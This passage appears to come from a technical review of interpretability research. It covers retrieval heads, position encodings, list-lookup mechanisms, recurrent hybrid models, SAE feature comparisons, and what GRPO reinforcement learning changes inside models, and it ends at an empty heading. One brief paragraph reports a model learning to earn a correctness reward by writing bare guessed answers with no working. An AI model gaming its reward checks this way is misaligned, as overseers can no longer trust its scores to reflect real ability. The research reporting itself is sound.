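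A practical test found a smaller difference. The researchers trained a small network to predict from the model's final hidden state which heads would retrieve at each step. They then used the top five to choose which passages the model could see when it answered questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.56 with these heads and 0.51 with five fixed ones. Three other models improved by less than 0.02, and Llama 3.2 3B did better with the fixed heads. Researchers also still use fixed lists. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving answers about long texts, starts from heads identified in advance.

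The claim that a small, fixed set of heads does the retrieving therefore holds more narrowly than researchers thought. Only a few heads copy at any moment, but they come from a much larger pool, so the best 20 are a useful but incomplete summary.

### Finding an answer without copying it

The copying test has a more serious gap, because people often ask about a text in words it does not use. If a text says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, someone might ask who has been to Paris. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" could help the model answer "Yuki", but it would get no credit because the model writes a different token. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) had already warned that the test could miss retrieval by meaning.

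Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore scored heads by what they write. If a head gives position $j$ the attention weight $\alpha_j$ and reads the value $v_j$ there, its contribution to the logit of the correct answer $y$ is

$$\phi_j = u_y^\top\,(\alpha_j W_O v_j),$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix and $u_y$ is the row for $y$ in the model's final matrix. The researchers added up these contributions over the needle and subtracted the amount they would expect from an equally long stretch of the surrounding text.

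With all its heads active, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on questions that required understanding the needle. Disabling the 50 heads that ranked highest on the new measure reduced its score to zero, while disabling 50 heads from the 2024 copying test reduced it to 0.292. Without the newly identified heads, the model could still recall facts from training and do arithmetic, so the damage was fairly specific to retrieval.

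Part of the improvement came from comparing the needle with the surrounding text. When the researchers kept that comparison but used attention alone, disabling the top 50 heads lowered the score to 0.148. In the largest Gemma 3 model they tested, the attention-only version often found more important heads. The texts in this experiment were also only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Still, the heads from the 2024 test clearly account for literal copying much better than for retrieval in general.

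### How a model represents position

A model can find something in a long text by its position as well as its content. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists the way models use position information as one of the field's open questions. The comparison of queries and keys described earlier ignores distance, so a key gets the same match score whether it is five tokens back or 50,000.

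Most current models add this information with rotary position embedding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to its position in the text. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the match between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $j$ is

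$$(R_m q)^\top (R_j k) = q^\top R_{j-m}\, k,$$

which depends on the distance between the two positions but not on where the pair is in the text.

RoPE can work poorly at distances beyond those in training. Some developers therefore use mixed position schemes, which treat position differently in different layers. In Command R7B, three of every four attention layers use RoPE but attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. The fourth attends to the whole text but has no position encoding (NoPE). RoPE never has to represent a distance of more than 4,096 tokens, however long the text is. Attending to fewer tokens also saves computation. The NoPE layers must get order from other information, such as what the RoPE layers have written to the residual stream.

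### Three ways to find an item in a list

Researchers had concluded from very short lists that models find items by their position. Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and is then asked what Tim loves. On this account, the model works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the food or drink from that pair.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found two more mechanisms. The *lexical* mechanism finds the pair that contains "Tim". The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, "tea", which the model worked out in an earlier step. This mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?", because the model cannot find "Tim" by searching for a position marked with "tea". Each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the position of "Tim" cannot contain information about the "tea" that comes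 after it.

Activation patching can tell the three apart. The researchers ran the model on a second list, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the activation at the end of this prompt into the run on the first list, just before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

- "Jam" if the activation says to use the second pair (*positional*).
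- "Ale" if it says to find Ann's pair (*lexical*).
- "Pie" if it points to the word "pie" (*reflexive*).

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

With 20 items, the positional mechanism worked well near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There it pointed vaguely to a region, and the model often chose a neighbouring item. The researchers described this with a formula for the logit of item $i$:

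$$Y_i = w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, and the other two terms each raise the logit of a single item. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.95. The purely positional account scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50).

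When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the items, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for items in the first half of the list, except the first. This may help explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

A positional mechanism explains how models retrieve from the short lists on which researchers first found it, but the claim that they retrieve by position alone is false in general.

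### Position schemes change the balance

All nine models in that study used RoPE in every layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching test on 22 models from eight families, nine of which use mixed position schemes. They ran 29 versions of the task with 20 items each and counted how often the patched model followed the positional ($P$), lexical ($L$) or reflexive ($R$) mechanism. Their measure of reliance on position is

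$$r_{\mathrm{pos}} = \frac{P}{L+R}.$$

A model that used all three equally often would score 0.5. Models with RoPE in every layer scored between 0.59 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 1.85 (Qwen2.5 72B), and models with mixed schemes scored between 0.28 (Gemma 4 2B) and 0.53 (Command R7B).

The two groups do not overlap in the combined results, but the gap between them is small and does not appear in every task. The paper concludes that ordinary RoPE models rely mainly on position. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 of these models, but in nine of them the other two together were more common. However, the measure may understate the role of position, because it leaves out answers that match none of the mechanisms exactly. These made up 22–43% of all answers in the RoPE models, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such answers cluster around the item that the positional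 mechanism selects.

The models differ in many ways besides position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models, each with 665 million parameters and the same training setup. The first used RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second used a 128-token attention window in half its layers. The third had the same windows but no RoPE in its full-attention layers. The table gives the results for the versions trained on texts of 16,000 tokens.

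| Test | RoPE, full attention | RoPE, half the layers local | RoPE only in local layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on position ($r_{\mathrm{pos}}$) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Classifier identifies an item's place in the list | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Classifier identifies the object paired with an item | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Score for finding every value stored under one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
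| Score for choosing among four similar keys | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

Reliance on position fell only when RoPE was missing from the layers that see the whole text. The absolute values are lower than in the larger models because this comparison used a single task that favours the lexical mechanism. Classifiers trained on the models' activations suggest that reliance fell because the third model represents an item's place in the list less clearly, though it still represents the item's content just as well.

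The change helped with some kinds of retrieval and hurt others. The third model was much better at collecting several relevant values from a long text, but worse at picking the right one of four keys that shared two of their four words. When it got this task wrong in texts of 32,000 tokens, it usually returned the value of a competing key. Reliance on position does not explain everything, though, because the second model also did worse than the first with similar keys, despite relying on position at least as much. At 32,000 tokens, about half of the second model's errors were of another kind, mostly meaningless repetition. With only one small model of each design, some of the differences could also come from chance in training.

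Lists of 20 short clauses are only a few hundred tokens long, so the comparison of 22 models shows which mechanisms they have learned but not how they behave on very long texts. All three mechanisms exist in both groups of models, but the earlier finding that position is the most common one holds only for models with RoPE in every layer.

### A first look at models with recurrent layers

Enouen and Galhotra briefly ran the same test on three hybrid models, which have recurrent layers in place of most attention layers. Qwen3.5 4B scored 0.72, within the range of the RoPE models. RecurrentGemma 2B scored 0.59 and Granite 4.0-H 1B scored 0.60, close to the lowest RoPE model. Granite's attention layers have no position encoding, yet it relied on position more than any of the transformers with mixed schemes. Its recurrent layers may supply the position information, since they process the text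 in order.

These ratios describe only part of what RecurrentGemma and Granite do, because nearly half of their predictions fit none of the three mechanisms. The two models may retrieve information in a way that researchers have not yet identified. Their small size could also be the reason, since 43% of the answers from Qwen3 1.7B, a small but ordinary transformer, fit none of the mechanisms either.

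## Models that replace most attention with recurrent layers

Developers of hybrid models replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which keep only a fixed-size state. This avoids most of the computation and memory that attention needs on long inputs, but it also removes many of the parts that interpretability researchers know best. Induction heads and retrieval heads are attention heads, and a recurrent layer does not produce a grid of attention weights. Enouen and Galhotra briefly tested hybrids and measured which retrieval mechanisms the models use, but not which layers carry out those mechanisms.

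### A memory of fixed size

Most recurrent layers in current hybrids are forms of linear attention. Like ordinary attention, linear attention computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ at each position $t$. It doesn't store the keys and values separately, but adds their product to a single matrix $S$, which it then multiplies by the query to get its output $o_t$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (k_i^\top q_t)\, v_i.$$

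The output is a sum of all the values so far, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Ordinary attention also computes a weighted sum, but it first exponentiates the match scores and divides them by their total, so it has to keep every key.

Suppose a layer reads "cherry=steel, mango=wood" and stores each pair in one step. Let the key for "cherry" be $(1, 0)$ and the value for "steel" $(3, 1)$. Let the key for "mango" be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value for "wood" $(2, 4)$. Starting from an empty state, the two steps give

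$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 2.4 \\ 1.6 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.2 & 3.4 \\ 1.6 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A query equal to the key for "mango" returns $(3.8, 4.6)$ instead of $(2, 4)$. The keys for "mango" and "cherry" have a match score of 0.6, so the layer returns "wood" plus 0.6 times "steel". Keys at right angles would not interfere, but there isn't room for many of them, as with features in superposition. Ordinary attention can suppress a partial match by using a larger query. With a query ten times as large, "mango" would get 98% of the attention and "cherry" 2%. In linear attention, a larger query enlarges both parts of the answer by the same factor.

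Newer designs manage the state more carefully. A gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token, shrinks the old state before each new entry. With a gate of 0.9 at every step, an entry would fade to about 0.5% of its strength after 50 tokens. The delta rule corrects an entry instead of simply adding to it. Before the layer writes a new value, it checks what the state already returns for that key and removes it. Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention in the Qwen3.5 models, does both:

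$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta_t$ controls how much of the old entry the layer replaces. With $\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$, the query for "mango" now returns exactly $(2, 4)$. The query for "cherry" returns about $(3.1, 3.0)$ instead of $(3, 1)$, so the older entry is still distorted.

Mamba, another common design, comes from work on state-space models but does something similar. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, give its update as

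$$h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t + D x_t.$$

The state $h_t$ corresponds to $S_t$, $\bar A$ works like a gate, and $\bar B$, $x_t$ and $C$ roughly correspond to the key, value and query. Mamba computes several of these quantities from the current token, so it can retain some tokens longer than others.

### How hybrids combine the two

Qwen3.5 models repeat a pattern of three linear-attention layers followed by one ordinary attention layer. The 9-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, 24 of them linear. IBM's Granite 4.0-H hybrids have only four attention layers out of 40, and the rest use Mamba-2. Other hybrids run the two kinds of attention in parallel within the same layer.

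Recurrent layers can use much less memory than attention. For a model with a billion parameters and an input of about 8,000 tokens, Bae and colleagues calculate that a transformer needs 256 megabytes to store its keys and values, while Mamba's state takes 13.4 megabytes. In their tests, models made entirely of Mamba layers retrieved information from long texts poorly, but hybrids that kept some attention did it well.

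The few remaining attention layers may do the retrieving. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced much of a hybrid model's advantage at retrieval to a small number of attention heads. If the attention layers did all the retrieving, researchers could look for retrieval heads in the eight attention layers of Qwen3.5-9B and mostly ignore the other 24.

### Looking up a word in a hybrid

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested what the other layers contribute. They gave models a dictionary of eight pairs, including "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked a question such as "What is the value of mango?" They supplied the start of the reply, "The value of mango is", so the model only had to predict "wood" as the next token. They wrote 100 prompts in each of three formats. In the basic format, each of their four main models answered at least 99% of the prompts correctly.

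Zeng and colleagues first cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn and checked which of the eight values the remaining layers favoured. Up to layer 18 (counting from zero), the model did no better than guessing. Keeping layer 19, an attention layer, raised its accuracy to 67% of the way from guessing to the full model's level. Scores on general-knowledge benchmarks instead rose gradually with depth. They call layer 19 the reader. On this evidence alone, the attention-only explanation looks right.

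They then intervened on the linear-attention layers in blocks of three, leaving the MLPs and attention layers in place. When they set the fifth block's output to zero, the model still answered every question correctly, but the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, and the model's preference for the right answer over an alternative halved. Two later attention layers had retrieved the answer instead. In two smaller models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Granite 4.0-1B, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13% and zero, respectively.

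Transplanting the block's output gave a much clearer result. Suppose two prompts contain the same dictionary, but one asks about "cherry" and the other about "mango". The researchers recorded the fifth block's output at the last position of the "cherry" prompt and inserted it at the same position in the "mango" prompt. The model then answered "steel", the correct answer for "cherry". This worked in 97–99% of cases, depending on the format. It never worked with any other block's output.

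In Qwen3.5-9B, this block carries the main signal about which key the question names, which decides the answer when present. The blocks after it carry a weaker signal that is enough for the later attention layers when the main one is missing. Anyone who only ran ablations would therefore have concluded that the model didn't need this block.

### What the linear-attention layers compute

Zeng and colleagues call the fifth block the Address block because it specifies which entry to look up. It does this mainly by building the reader's query rather than by changing the keys of the dictionary entries. To test this, the researchers computed the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block, and the other taken from a normal run. With the query from the run without the block, the reader attended most to the right entry in only about half the prompts. With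 the keys from that run, it did so in all of them.

It gets the information from its recurrent state. The researchers ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of the three layers from one run to the other, and let the model process its own last token. This redirected 99% of answers. Replacing only the block's input at the last position, and not its state, redirected none. By the last token, the state already contains the information that the question is about "mango".

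The arrangement resembles the induction circuit, except that the earlier layers prepare the query instead of the keys. The standard test for retrieval heads might have found the heads in the reader, because those heads attend to the token the model is about to write. The test could not have found the Address block, which contains no attention heads.

Zeng and colleagues also identify an Encode block, the first three layers, whose removal reduces retrieval accuracy to 1%. But removing the block damages the whole model, so the drop is limited evidence of a role in retrieval. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rises from 10.6 to 1,059. When the researchers replaced the block with a simple linear function applied to each token separately, retrieval accuracy returned to 100% and perplexity fell to 44.7. For this task, the Encode block only needs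 to pass on which token is at each position, without combining information across positions.

The task is synthetic because standard benchmarks mix retrieval with stored knowledge and reasoning, and because a transplant requires two prompts that differ only in the key. But the prompts are short, and the prepared reply repeats the key just before the answer, so the Address block has to carry "mango" across only a couple of tokens. The experiments do not show whether the block would still build the query if the question described the key in other words, or if the dictionary were 100,000 tokens back, as in the long inputs that make hybrids attractive.

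### Moving a block from one model to another

Qwen and Granite come from different developers and use different kinds of linear attention. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the two models' Address blocks perform the same computation by replacing one model's block with the other's. The models represent information differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate activations entering and leaving the inserted block, without changing either model's own weights.

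The table compares the results with two controls. One replaces the missing block with a linear function of each token. The other inserts the new block but switches off its linear attention, leaving only its MLPs.

| Block moved | Accuracy with block removed | Linear function instead | New block, linear attention off | New block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite 4.0-1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
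| Granite 4.0-1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite 4.0-7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

The controls show that the fitted maps did not solve the task by themselves. The transplanted linear attention restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases but worked poorly in the last. The researchers measured that case at the reader, where the intact model scores 75%, so that later layers could not compensate. Granite 4.0-7B splits the work between two blocks separated by an attention layer, and the researchers had to run the two blocks together without that layer.

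This supports weak universality (shared algorithms) more than strong universality (shared representations), because the blocks needed translation to work in each other's models. The inserted blocks only had to support the eight-entry lookup, so how well the result extends to harder tasks is unknown.

### Larger models use several blocks

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant tests on six Qwen3.5 models. The percentages appear to be averages over the three prompt formats, which would explain why the 9-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 100% it reached in the basic format.

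| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the four smaller models, one block guides the first reader, which influences the later ones. In the two largest, different blocks guide different readers, and no single block can redirect the answer. Finding the Address block in a small Qwen model therefore wouldn't let someone control retrieval in a large one through a single block.

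Size is probably not the only reason. Even Granite 4.0-7B needs two blocks. Transplanting only the first changed the first reader's target but redirected just 3–6% of answers, while transplanting both redirected 90–100%. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model also has mixture-of-experts layers, and it depends on its Address blocks much more than the dense 27-billion-parameter model does. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show whether the mixture-of-experts layers cause the difference.

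### Which methods still worked?

Activation patching worked on these hybrids with fairly small changes. Researchers had to patch whole blocks, because transplanting any single layer of the Address block redirected no answers in either of the two Qwen models where they compared single-layer and whole-block patching. They could also patch the recurrent state, which ordinary transformers do not have. Ablation was still useful for finding damage but, as in dense models, it missed a component that others could replace.

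Other methods have carried over to purely recurrent models. Zeng and colleagues cite Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), who found that several interpretability methods for transformers also work on recurrent architectures. Zeng and colleagues also cite two studies that located factual recall in Mamba.

The evidence on steering is harder to assess. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, multiplied selected activations in one layer by two or five and reported an average improvement of 8.27% across seven recurrent models and six benchmarks. The original Mamba's largest reported gain was on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but in a separate comparison on IFEval, its next-token accuracy was 72.5% both with and without steering. The method also amplifies hundreds of directions at once, so the results don't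 show that researchers can steer a recurrent model toward one trait.

### Induction without attention heads

Mamba has no attention heads, so it cannot have induction heads in the usual sense, but it can still continue a repeated pattern. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, studied how a 130-million-parameter Mamba model does this by patching activations along specific paths through the network and measuring how much the logit of the correct token fell.

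In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a transformer needs attention heads in two layers to link "sat" to the preceding "cat" and copy "sat" when "cat" appears again. Mamba stores and retrieves this link mainly within one layer, layer 17. Before that layer updates its state, a short convolution combines the current token with the few tokens before it. This lets the layer write the link into its state when it reaches "on", one token after "sat".

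Wang and colleagues call this delay the off-by-one motif. They saw the same preference in an early look at another task, in which a model must identify which person in a sentence receives something. They don't know why the preference develops, since the layer could apparently write the information at "sat" without the delay.

Because of this delay, a researcher who applied a test designed for transformers and looked only at "sat" could wrongly conclude that Mamba has no induction mechanism. Patching what enters the state at "on" greatly lowered the logit of the correct word, while patching it at other positions, including "sat", had little effect. Mamba has an induction mechanism, as transformers do, but it uses different components and acts at a different position. The comparison was qualitative, and the researchers did not measure how much of Mamba's in-context learning depends on this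 circuit, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads in small transformers.

### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

Wang and colleagues also compared features, with a retrained copy of an unchanged model as a control. They fitted SAEs to every layer of their Mamba model and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data. They ran both models on a million tokens and recorded how strongly each feature fired on each token. For every Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity had the highest correlation with it, where 1 means that two features rise and fall together perfectly.

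They repeated the search with a second Pythia trained from a different random start, and with a second set of SAEs fitted to the original Pythia. They also made all these comparisons with 2.8-billion-parameter versions of the models.

| Comparison | Average best correlation, small models | Average best correlation, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia, two sets of SAEs | 0.806 | 0.878 |
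| Two separately trained Pythias | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

In the small models, switching from one Pythia to another lowered the average similarity by 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowered it by a further 0.044, so the new architecture lowered similarity less than ordinary retraining did. In the larger models, the new architecture lowered it more (0.055 against 0.031). In both cases the similarity was far above chance, since randomly constructed SAEs for the small models averaged below about 0.2.

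Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer would most often have its closest match around Mamba's twelfth.

The averages partly reflect how many simple features the models have. Features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features for broader themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but react most strongly to different examples. The average also varies with the architecture, and was only 0.61 between Pythia and RWKV, another recurrent design.

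### Two very different percentages

Other comparisons seem to contradict each other. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in Pythia-70M. Mohan and colleagues report that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer.

Nagaraj and colleagues compared one middle layer from each model on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature fired on a token, not how strongly. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. This is similar to the overlap score for text and image circuits.

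A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its similarity to its best match in Pythia was above 0.35. If two features each fire on 100 tokens and share 52 of them, they cover 148 tokens together, so their similarity is 52/148, or just over 0.35. Two features can therefore count as aligned even if almost half the tokens that activate one do not activate the other.

The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the scores. The best matches all scored between 0.234 and 0.411, and nearly all were above 0.35. If the two features in the highest-scoring pair each fired on 100 tokens, they would share about 58. A threshold of 0.5 would require features that fire equally often to share two thirds of their tokens, and it would have reduced the 99.98% to zero.

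It is also unclear how much of the similarity is due to chance. A Pythia feature that fired on every token would score 0.4 with any Mamba feature that fired on 40% of tokens, whatever either feature represented. A few very active Pythia features could therefore produce high scores for many Mamba features. Nagaraj and colleagues had no random baseline to rule this out, and they acknowledge that a future study should include one. Pythia's dictionary was also larger than Mamba's (32,768 features versus 12,288), which makes it easier to find a good match.

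The narrow range of scores is also suspicious. Wang and colleagues found near-perfect matches, with correlations above 0.95, for more than a quarter of Pythia's features. At least some of these simple features should fire on almost the same tokens in both models, giving Jaccard scores close to 1. The two studies did not use identical models and layers, but the absence of any score above 0.411 suggests that a problem with the SAEs, or the decision to count even the weakest activations, hid real matches.

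The 5% figure comes from a single sentence in an appendix, which doesn't define "transferable" or give a threshold. Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba with GPT-2 Small, which was trained on different data, so the architecture may not be the only reason for the low figure. Their SAE compresses 768 numbers into 230, whereas the usual kind expands them into a large dictionary, so its "features" are a different kind of unit from those the other two studies compared.

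The same passage reports an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23. If the measures are sound, many features in the two models may fire in similar circumstances but do different things. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Nagaraj and colleagues tested for this, because they matched features by when the features fire. Researchers could test whether matched features do the same thing by steering with each feature in a pair and comparing the effects on the output. They would need to run the same test on two separately trained transformers, because matched features may not have identical effects there either.

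## What reinforcement learning for reasoning changes inside a model

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters but not its architecture. Researchers can therefore use activation patching, SAEs and steering on the trained model without the adaptations that mixture-of-experts and recurrent layers required. What they find may still differ from what they found in the base model (the model before this training). The earlier findings should largely carry over if training mostly teaches the model to make better use of features it already has. If training builds new features, a description of the base model would leave out some of what makes the trained model better at reasoning.

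### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
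3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in the other answers become less likely.

For answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

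If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The algorithm also limits how much a token's probability can change in one update and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy.

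The model can therefore learn only from correct answers that it already writes occasionally. This makes it plausible that training reuses mechanisms the model already has, but the model might still develop new ones to produce those answers reliably.

The program also rewards lucky guesses, because it checks only the final answer. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a single geometry problem. The model sometimes earned the reward by writing the correct number with no working. After 58 training steps, the average length of its answers had fallen from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, had fallen from 65% to 48%. The changes that reinforcement learning makes inside a model depend on which answers it happens to reward.

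### Steering the base model towards the trained one

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on maths problems. They fitted one SAE with 12,288 features to layer 27 of 28 and applied it to 13 checkpoints, starting with the base model. Each feature kept the same direction throughout, so they could measure how its average activity changed.

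Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that became more active respond to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. The ones that became less active respond to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases. Earlier layers, analyzed with separate SAEs, changed much less. The largest change at layer 6 was about a fifth of the largest at layer 27.

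They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activations at layer 27. The table shows the results at the steering strength that worked best. The checking program looks for the required format, which is a pair of tags or a box around the final answer.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
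| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues conclude that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training. They do not show how they calculated this figure, and in their table the steered model does slightly better than the trained one on all three measures. Steering mostly recovers a formatting habit. In one of their examples, the base model correctly works out that the answer is 7 but leaves out the tags, while the trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and includes them. When answers are scored without regard to format, the three models differ by at most six percentage points, within the sampling error. This training run barely improved the model's reasoning, so the experiment can't show where improved reasoning comes from.

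Another of their experiments gives better evidence of reuse. They found 29 grade-school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then ran the base model 64 times on each problem, sampling tokens at random. It solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct. Some of these successes may have been lucky, but luck alone can't easily explain a rate that high. For these problems, training made an existing ability more reliable.

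### One direction per weight matrix

Looking at the parameters themselves gives a different kind of evidence. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each weight matrix of a base model from the same matrix after training. They then split the difference into a sum of simple parts, in order of size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

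Each part measures how strongly the input points in the direction $v_i$ and writes a proportional amount of the direction $u_i$ to the output, scaled by $\sigma_i$. The researchers kept only the largest part for each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole difference, and added it to the base model. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered an average of 99.17% of the trained model's performance on reasoning problems.

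They describe this as recovering over 99% of the gain, which is probably an overstatement. In their main tests, they divide the reconstructed model's accuracy by the fully trained model's. If the base model scores 60%, the trained model 80% and the reconstruction 78%, that ratio is 97.5%, but the reconstruction has recovered only 90% of the gain.

Changing one direction per matrix would still make 224 separate changes in a model with 32 layers and seven large matrices in each. Even a simple change could create a new feature. For example, a single added part could detect that a calculation is finished and write this to a direction that no earlier component used. The result therefore shows that the useful change is compact, but not whether it adds anything new.

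Tools built for a base model might still work better after reinforcement learning than after other kinds of training. Cai and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, and with distillation, which trains it to imitate another model. Those two methods changed the weights ten to a hundred times as much, and the largest part of the change was not enough to reproduce their effect. They also visibly shifted the vectors that represent individual tokens, while reinforcement learning hardly moved them. An SAE fitted to the base model would probably still fit better after the smaller change, but this would need to be tested directly.

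### A few changed tokens

The change in what a model writes can also be small. Researchers reported in May 2026 that reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of token at only 1–4% of positions. Cai and colleagues similarly found that changing a small number of tokens was enough to nearly match the fully trained model's performance.

In a 1,000-token answer, 1–4% is 10 to 40 different choices. Each one changes the text the model continues from, so a single choice between "so the answer is" and "let me check" can determine the result. The low percentage fits the idea that the model could already do each step, but it doesn't explain how the trained model detects the few places where it should choose differently.

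In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Constantin Venhoff and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn when to use abilities that base models already have. They steered base models towards particular reasoning behaviours, using a trained reasoning model to decide when to apply each one. On maths problems, this recovered up to 91% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models while steering only 12% of tokens. The base models must already have been capable of much of the reasoning. But the timing came from a reasoning model, and deciding when to check a result is itself a computation that may require new features.

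Du and colleagues found a similar limit. They identified a small set of features that their trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these features lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. The arithmetic features were also active when the base model occasionally solved a problem. Yet forcing them to be active in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added. The features stayed active while the trained model wrote its answer but faded in the base model.

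So reinforcement learning may reuse the base model's features and add a new mechanism that keeps them active. In that case, a list of the base model's features would still be correct, but it would omit the change that matters most for reasoning.

### Thirteen features that seem to emerge

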